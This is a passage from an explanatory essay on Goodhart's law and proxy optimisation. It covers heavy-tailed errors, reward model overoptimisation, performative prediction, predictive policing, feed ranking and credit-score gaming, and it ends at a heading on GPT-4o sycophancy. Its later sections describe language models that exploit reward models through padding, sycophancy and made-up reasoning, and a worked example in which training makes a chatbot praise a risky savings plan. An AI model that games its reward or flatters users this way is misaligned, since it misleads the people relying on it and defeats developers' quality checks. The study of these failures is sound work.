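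The same research group has since made a broader case for algorithms. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimate that algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education each bring large social benefits at no net cost to the government, which they call a "free lunch". They recommend more work on developing and carefully evaluating such tools, but do not conclude that governments should necessarily expand these programmes. Wang and colleagues would require much the same careful evaluation before a tool is used at all.

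### What a better prediction is worth

An institution that can help $k$ people gains from a better way of choosing them only if the people it now picks benefit more than those it would otherwise have picked. If the average benefit is $b_{\text{new}}$ under the new method and $b_{\text{old}}$ under the old one, the gain is

$$k\,\big(b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}\big),$$

from which the institution must subtract the cost of the new method. Greater accuracy adds nothing if the two averages are the same.

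Perdomo and colleagues argue that this was probably the situation in Wisconsin. They trained one model on all the information about students and another only on facts about their schools and districts, such as size and local income. Each model picked the 11% of students it rated at highest risk from a test set of about 40,000. The students picked by the full model were at greater risk, as 61% of them graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model. But if help raises every student's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points, helping either group of 4,400 students produces about 220 more on-time graduates.

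The argument depends on help working equally well for both groups, but the data are too noisy to confirm this. If help does more for students who are close to graduating, as the reminders did for students who were close to applying, the cheaper school-level model could be the better choice. If it does more for those least likely to graduate, individual scores would be worth having. Individual scores also identify struggling students in good schools, whom a school-level model misses.

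Targeting schools instead of individual students makes other kinds of help possible, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was "much more actionable". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of the state's dropouts, so the state has little need for a model to find them. At a 2025 conference, Perdomo and colleagues presented the study as a reason to question individual predictions wherever deep inequality drives the outcome. They caution against applying the Wisconsin result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

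In the New York experiment, better targeting increased the benefit, but its value depends on the cost per student. Reminding the best-chosen half of the students achieved about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone, the same as reminding a random three-quarters of them. Good targeting therefore saved the cost of reminding another quarter, or about 6,300 students. At $1 per student for text messages, the saving is $6,300, which is probably less than the cost of the analysis, so the university would do better to remind everyone. If the help were tutoring at $1,000 per student and its effects varied in the same way, the saving would be $6.3 million.

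## What strong optimisation does to a proxy

The City University of New York could use rough estimates of who would benefit from a reminder because it was choosing half of its students. If it had chosen only the ten students with the highest estimates out of 25,167, errors would have mattered much more, because a large error can put a student in the top ten. With any proxy, the more strongly people select or train for a high score, the more the errors in the score determine the result.

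In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the other examples come from Manheim and Garrabrant.

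| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score. | A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets some tall people who play badly. |
| Extremal | The proxy stops tracking the goal at extreme values. | Gauges read too low in winds stronger than their design allows, so the readings no longer match the damage. |
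| Causal | Someone changes the proxy in a way that leaves the goal unchanged. | A teacher raises pupils' grades, which teaches them nothing. |
| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the proxy. | A bounty on dead cobras in colonial India supposedly led people to breed them. |

Regressional and extremal failures can occur even if nobody tampers with the measure, and most of the mathematics concerns them.

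### A score of 3 that is worth 1.5

Suppose a language model writes many draft answers to a question and a program scores them. Each score is

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is the draft's true quality and $\xi$ is the program's error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

If a draft scores 3, its quality and error add up to 3. They have the same distribution, so neither is likely to be the larger, and the expected value of each is 1.5. The full calculation gives the same answer. The probability that a draft scoring 3 has quality $g$ is proportional to

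$$e^{-g^2/2}\; e^{-(3-g)^2/2} \;=\; e^{-9/4}\; e^{-(g-1.5)^2},$$

which is a bell curve centred on 1.5. For other variances, the expected quality is

$$E[G \mid M=m] = m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}.$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a version of this formula and points out that expected quality always rises with the score. The draft with the top score is therefore still the best choice, although its score will usually overstate its quality.

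*Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind of failure to deal with, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. The correction can change which draft ranks first if some scores are more reliable than others. A draft that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 is worth 1.5 on average, while one that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 is worth 2.

### Rare, large errors

Now suppose the scoring program malfunctions on one draft in 1,000. Its errors on those drafts still average 0, but their standard deviation is 10 instead of 1.

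| Score | Expected quality without malfunctions | Expected quality with malfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 3.50 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.08 |

Malfunctions hardly matter at a score of 3, but they produce about 96% of the scores of 7. Roughly one draft in 4,100 scores above 7, so the highest-scoring of 10,000 drafts will usually be barely better than average. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 would work much better.

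Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors can make extreme selection worthless. As the required score rises, the expected quality of the drafts that reach it returns to the average for all drafts. The malfunctioning program's errors resemble heavy-tailed ones but are technically light-tailed, so expected quality would slowly rise again at scores far above 8.

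The proof requires quality and error to be independent, and quality to have a finite average. The errors must be subexponential, which means roughly that when two errors add up to a huge number, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. Huge errors must also be much more common than huge quality. Precisely, for some $p>1$,

$$\frac{t^p\,P(G>t)}{P(\xi>t)} \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

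Kwa and colleagues also prove that expected quality can grow without limit as the required score rises. This holds if quality and the error $\xi$ are independent, quality has a finite average but no upper limit, and $P(\xi>t+1)/P(\xi>t)$ tends to zero, as it does for normally distributed errors.

Selection can even become harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with independent errors. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises and then levels off as selection gets stricter. With a power law, which has a heavier tail, it rises and then falls back towards the average. A poor draft needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more it overshoots on average. Among the drafts that pass, the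 worst therefore tend to have the highest scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are thick-tailed, selecting a smaller top fraction than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between score and goal. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 would justify selecting no less than about the top half, and 0.99 no less than the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be far too cautious. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, harm begins at around the top one in four million, but the rule sets the limit at one in 256.

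El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the system, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099 on that measure but only 986 on true satisfaction, while another version scored 56,539 on true satisfaction. They don't treat such a simple simulation as strong evidence about real systems.

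### When the law is mild

Independence is a convenient assumption but often an unrealistic one. A program that rewards long answers, for example, makes larger errors on padded drafts, which are also worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. If quality and error are jointly normal with mean 0, variances $a$ and $b$, and covariance $c$, then for high thresholds

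$$E[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The numerator of this fraction, $a+c$, is the covariance between score and quality, so in this normal case stricter selection keeps helping as long as the two are positively correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than error, which guarantees a positive correlation. The correlation *among the top scorers* still shrinks to zero as selection gets stricter, because their scores are bunched just above the threshold while their quality continues to vary. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign* Goodhart. Someone who looked only at the top scorers might conclude that the measure had stopped working, even though it had worked well for selecting them.

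*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises similar results for other distributions. Optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail grows heavier than the goal's.

Dependence between error and quality can also make things much worse. In another of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors occur mainly when quality is low, and expected quality falls to its minimum as the required score rises. In one version, doubling the required score cuts expected quality to a quarter. Quality falls faster when the errors have a *lighter* tail, so light tails alone don't guarantee safety. Kwa and colleagues give a simpler case in which errors are normally distributed for drafts of middling quality and zero for all others. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from middling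 drafts.

### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can fail even if it perfectly measures everything it covers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommendation feed whose designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's total value is the sum of the four. The attributes compete for users' attention and screen space, so the model caps the sum of their squares at 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, because well-being is very hard to measure.

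Suppose the feed starts with a random ranking that is good for diversity and well-being, and then shifts resources evenly towards the two measured attributes.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first changes are worthwhile because the feed gains a lot of revenue and engagement for a small loss of diversity and well-being. The last changes give up a whole point each of diversity and well-being for 0.07 points each of revenue and engagement, but the proxy still rises because it omits the two attributes that fall.

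Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in a broad class of cases, optimising a proxy as far as possible drives every attribute it omits to its lowest possible level. Their model assumes that more of any attribute is better but uses up more of a shared resource. The result requires that the proxy rise with every attribute it includes and omit at least one, and that the optimisation converge.

People's welfare can fall without limit only if two further conditions hold. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the feasible states that reach any given total value must lie within finite limits. Diminishing returns can ensure the second condition. For example, it holds if each attribute contributes separately to value and to resource use, the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and raising an attribute always uses some minimum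 amount of the resource.

The extreme conclusion depends heavily on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In the table they stop at zero, so the feed's value ends only slightly below where it started. The model also assumes that a system can trade any attribute for any other. If users who had better conversations were also happier in the community, improving engagement would raise well-being even if nobody measured it.

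### Reward models pushed too far

Chatbot developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then use its scores as a proxy for quality. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the chatbot itself to write answers that score higher.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens as either method applies more optimisation. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

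They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the new distribution of answers $P$ has moved from the original $Q$:

$$K = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling this is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000. With $d=\sqrt{K}$, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

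The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, but in both, $\alpha$ reflects the initial gain and $\beta$ the strength of the later decline. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to the starting score at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

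Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was weaker. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may continue to reward length even when extra length no longer helps. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline, because the gold score would then have kept rising.

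Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The scores of tens of thousands of texts looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring texts found only small gains, and these came from texts that a chatbot would almost never write. They suspect that the decline in the 2022 experiments came from dependence between error and quality. This is compatible with the extremal explanation, since unfamiliar answers could be both worse and harder to score. But testing two models can't rule out heavy tails in others, and Kwa and colleagues allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

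Later work found the same decline in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the stand-in for quality. A simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists wordiness, sycophancy and made-up reasoning among the habits that raise a proxy score without improving the answers.

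The 2022 experiments had found no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is now the number of comparisons. Optimising beyond about $K=\log M$ then brings little benefit and risks a decline. In this idealised formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only 41%.

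They tested the role of data with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. A curve based on $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels contained no noise. The judge was again a model, so neither this experiment nor the 2022 one measures the gap between a judge's labels and what people want.

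### When to stop

If errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, a developer could optimise until the gains no longer covered the cost. But nobody can see the errors directly, so the developer needs a second measure that is closer to the goal and plays no part in training or selection. People could rate a sample of the winning answers at $n=10$, 100 and 1,000, and the developer could stop increasing $n$ when the ratings stop improving, which is called *early stopping*. A developer who tries 50 versions and keeps the one with the best ratings is also selecting for errors in the ratings, and needs fresh ratings to find out how good that version is.

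*Regularisation* discourages large changes during training. Developers commonly maximise the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training with the penalty gave no better gold score at a given distance than training without it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They had some evidence that this result depended on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests matching the permitted distance to the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising $K$ by no more than about 2.3.

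A KL penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. If one answer in a million scores above 1,000 because of an error, training that makes such answers appear once in 100 raises the average score by about 10 or more. The KL divergence is only 0.08, compared with 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a system can reach any average reward with a divergence as close to zero as one likes. Capping the reward prevents this but can create a new mismatch. A trading system with capped rewards, for instance, would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

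Developers can also update the proxy during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh comparisons each time, raises the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and retraining does not reduce the ordinary noise that lowers $\alpha$.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make a similar recommendation for omitted attributes. People should pick the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, let the system improve those a little, and then choose again. They prove that each step helps if it is small enough and the system doesn't waste resources. People could also keep the omitted attributes fixed, but this is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. In the feed example, further tests of revenue and engagement would show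 steady improvement through the last row of the table, while even a rough survey of community well-being could reveal the decline.

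## When people and institutions respond to the metric

A lender that expects a customer to miss payments may charge more interest, which makes missed payments more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Traffic forecasts can change which roads drivers take, and recommendations can change what people like.

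Ordinary training treats the data as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues instead write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear once an institution acts on a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on those data:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\;\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice because the model both makes the predictions and changes the outcomes.

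### A stable model may not be the best one

Suppose that when everyone pays the same interest rate, half of a lender's customers have a 70% chance of missing a payment and the other half have a 30% chance. The lender then starts setting rates by predicted risk. For every 10 percentage points that a prediction is above 50%, the extra interest adds 2 percentage points to the customer's real risk. Predictions below 50% reduce the real risk in the same way.

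A model trained on the old data predicts that 70% of the riskier group will miss a payment. Once the lender acts on that prediction, 74% do. The lender retrains the model, which now predicts 74%, and 74.8% miss a payment. With further retraining, both figures settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* when retraining it on the data it helped to produce yields the same model.

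The prediction with the lowest performative risk is different. With squared error as the loss, it is 83% for the riskier group, although only 77% of them then miss a payment. The average loss falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because the outcomes become more one-sided and so easier to predict. The lender improves its score by exaggerating the risk, which leads more of the riskier customers to miss payments and fewer of the safer ones. Performative risk measures how well the model predicts missed payments, so a low value doesn't mean that few people miss them.

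Stability is usually easier to achieve than the lowest performative risk, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a line of research that uses stability as a proxy for low risk. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is smooth and curves strongly enough, and if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Under similar conditions, stable models are close to the one with the lowest performative risk. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that thresholds also cause problems, because a tiny change in a score can turn an approval into a refusal and change the data abruptly.

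*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a model as stable if the data it induces cannot refute its optimality. This is a weak guarantee if the model also determines where people collect data.

### Patrols and recorded crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. In its simplest model, two districts have the same amount of crime and share one officer. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen with probability proportional to the crimes already on record there. A crime enters the records only if the officer is there to find it.

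Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls, then puts it back with another of the same colour. The table shows a short run that starts with one recorded crime in each district.

| New crimes recorded | Total in North | Total in South | Chance that the next patrol goes North |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
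| 3 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

In half of such runs, the first three new crimes all come from the same district. If the officer tossed a coin each day instead, this would happen in a quarter of runs.

Nothing in the process evens out the districts' shares of patrols. North's long-run share is equally likely to be any figure between 0 and 100%. A longer history of records makes the share steadier but also preserves any bias in those records. If past patrols left 150 records in North and 50 in South, North's share will almost certainly stay between 65% and 85%, even though the two districts have equal crime.

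When crime rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. But if each district starts with one record and neither has early luck, a rough calculation suggests it would take more than $10^{20}$ recorded crimes for the second district to get 99% of patrols. For real police forces with such a small gap, the starting records therefore affect where patrols go much more than this long-run tendency does.

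The divergence is faster when the gap is larger and the software gives old records less and less weight. Ensign and colleagues simulated this for the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most past incidents, 609 and 379. Based on estimated drug use, the districts had 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so patrols in proportion to crime would go to the first district 56.7% of the time. In the simulations, patrols eventually went there all the time.

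Crimes reported by residents reduce the problem, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If these reports have the same weight as officers' discoveries and residents report crime at its true rate, the first district's share under the urn formula is about 60%, close to 56.7%. But this result depends on equal reporting, which New York's tree and housing complaints give good reason to doubt.

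The proposed correction discards some of the crimes that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to North, the software discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in South. If the two areas have equal crime, they then add records at the same rate, since North's rate is proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 and South's to 0.1 × 0.9. The correction brought patrols close to the right shares in simulations of the urn and of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

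The correction accounts for how often officers visit each district, but not for what they do there. If they make arrests in one district for conduct they ignore in the other, the records will still be wrong, as with arrest labels in court. Ensign and colleagues accept that their correction may fail in that case.

### How a feed scores a post

Social media companies also collect data that depend on their models' earlier choices, since users can only click on posts they see. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its main feed. According to X (2026), a model uses a person's past activity to estimate the probability that they will like a post, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. The feed then ranks posts mainly by

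$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,P(\text{action}_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight X gives to each action. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of a later version of the code, lists many of the weights. The table applies four of them to two original posts, with made-up predictions for one user. The user follows both authors, but neither follows the user back.

| Action | Weight | Holiday photo | Political insult |
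|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20%, adds 0.100 | 5%, adds 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1%, adds 0.050 | 5%, adds 0.250 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 5 seconds, adds 0.020 | 20 seconds, adds 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01%, subtracts 0.023 | 0.05%, subtracts 0.117 |
| Score | | 0.147 | 0.238 |

The insult ranks higher mainly because of the replies it is likely to attract, and an angry reply has the same weight as a friendly one. If the user's chance of reporting the insult were 0.1% instead of 0.05%, its score would fall to 0.121 and the photo would come first. The photo would also come first, with a score of 0.297, if its author followed the user back, because the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other.

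The weights apply to predictions for one user, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, although some people concluded that it does. Reports are so rare that they need a very large weight to affect the ranking. The full system makes about 60 predictions per post and then adjusts the total, for example by multiplying it by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author.

The company can change these weights at any time. In March 2023, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like had a weight of 0.5, as it does now. That year, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that Twitter did not seem to predict whether users would pause on a post while scrolling. He approved, because people often stare at trashy posts they would never share. The newer code rewards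 every second of predicted viewing.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

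The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Users' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
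| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. It therefore raised engagement while showing users political tweets that they said they wanted less. For tweets in general, users' stated preference rose slightly along with engagement, so the audit does not show that engagement ranking gives people only what they dislike.

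The comparison may understate the algorithm's influence. People write with the ranking in mind and follow accounts it has shown them, so the algorithm also shapes the chronological feed. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the audit covers only about two weeks. According to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), a more recent study also found that X prioritises engagement. X showed more ragebait (content meant to provoke anger) to people who called themselves Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear.

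One alternative is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly 20 tweets each person had seen and choosing the ten that person had rated most welcome. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's. But almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also had fewer tweets from political opponents.

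People's stated preferences are therefore also a proxy. They may be closer to people's considered wishes than clicks are, but they leave out the people the posts attack. When Milli and colleagues used hostility to break ties between equally welcome tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more tweets from their own side. The simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, so it gives little indication of what a platform could achieve with millions.

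### Experiments that changed the ranking

Only an experiment can show whether changing the posts an algorithm promotes affects people's attitudes, since an audit just identifies those posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment with a browser extension that reordered X feeds as people opened them. A language model flagged posts that expressed attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. The extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

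In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment, with the changes starting after the third day. They rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made these feelings 2.1 degrees warmer than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Changes of this size equal about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though a larger study might have found a small one.

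*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. One ranking moved constructive posts up and moved insults and outrage down, and another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

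Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform. But people reported slightly worse experiences, especially with the added news and with a ranking that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for political violence. The effect on polarisation was significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten main outcomes and would be weak evidence on its own. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect, which makes the evidence stronger.

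Other experiments found no detectable effect on polarisation. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, and gave others fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. A chronological feed is a blunt change, though, because it removes the engagement ranking but not the hostile posts.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also suggest that switching an algorithm off may do little. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had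 no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed polarisation.

The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. A test that only removes the algorithm would miss this influence, because it persists through the accounts users still follow. The finding about switching the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from the majority who kept the default.

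The evidence that engagement ranking promotes angrier political posts than users want is stronger than the evidence that it makes users lastingly more hostile. These experiments all changed the feeds of a small number of people, while post authors still wrote for the usual ranking. If a platform changed its weights for everyone, politicians and journalists might write differently. Stray and colleagues expect this shift to increase the benefit, but experiments that change only a few people's feeds cannot measure it.

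### Raising a credit score

People also change their behaviour to get a better score. In the United States, someone with a poor credit record can become an authorised user of a relative's well-managed credit card, a practice called piggybacking. This can raise the person's credit score without making them more able to repay a loan. Paying off debts, by contrast, can raise both the score and the ability to repay.

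*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines *gaming* as a change that affects the score but not the true outcome, and *improvement* as one that affects both. To encourage improvement, a lender must base the score on things that cause repayment, not just things that predict it. For example, a well-managed card may predict repayment when people opened the account themselves, but not when they borrowed a relative's.

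Gaming a credit score can harm people who don't game it. Suppose 900 applicants have a score of 680 and 5% of them default. Another 100 reach 680 by piggybacking, and 15% of them default. The default rate at that score rises to 6%. A lender that accepts a default rate of at most 5% will now reject all 1,000 applicants, including the 900 whose risk has not changed. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies how a decision-maker who expects gaming can steer people towards improvement instead.

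The definition does not settle whether a response is wrong. A recent immigrant who has always paid bills on time may have no American credit record. Opening an account to build one counts as gaming because it raises the person's credit score without improving their ability to repay, even though it makes the score more accurate. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the two labels often carry a moral judgement, and cites the view that people can have a legitimate claim to some control over decisions about them, even if they exercise it by gaming.

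Performative effects make it harder to distinguish gaming from real improvement. In the lending example, a customer who lowers their predicted risk by 10 points through piggybacking pays less interest, which makes them 2 points less likely to miss a payment.

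## Language models trained on approval and ranked on tests

Chatbot developers train models to write answers that people like, and compare finished models by public votes and test scores. People can like an answer that doesn't help the person who asked, and a model can rise in a ranking without becoming more useful.

### From pairs of answers to a reward

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers to many prompts. Several reward signals rate each answer, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely.

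One common signal is a reward model trained on pairs of answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy of these predictions, so the best prediction is again the rate in the data. If 60% of raters prefer $A$, the best difference in scores is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

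Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a plan to put all their savings into a café. One answer praises the plan, and the other points out that the rent is higher than the café's likely income. If 60% of raters prefer the praise, its score is 0.41 higher. The difference would be the same if 60% of raters preferred one pancake recipe to another, because the data record only which answer each rater picked, not how much the choice mattered or what happened to someone who followed the advice.

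Training the chatbot to raise its score can then exaggerate the raters' preference. Under the usual KL penalty, with strength $\lambda$, the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If praise and a warning were equally likely at first, the odds of praise become $e^{0.41/\lambda}$ to 1. With $\lambda=1$ the chatbot praises the plan 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred praise. With $\lambda=0.1$ it does so 98% of the time, so only 2% of users would see the warning that 40% of raters preferred.

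Raters' approval is a good proxy for correctness only when they can check an answer and have no reason to dislike the truth, as with most questions about cooking.

### The GPT-4o update

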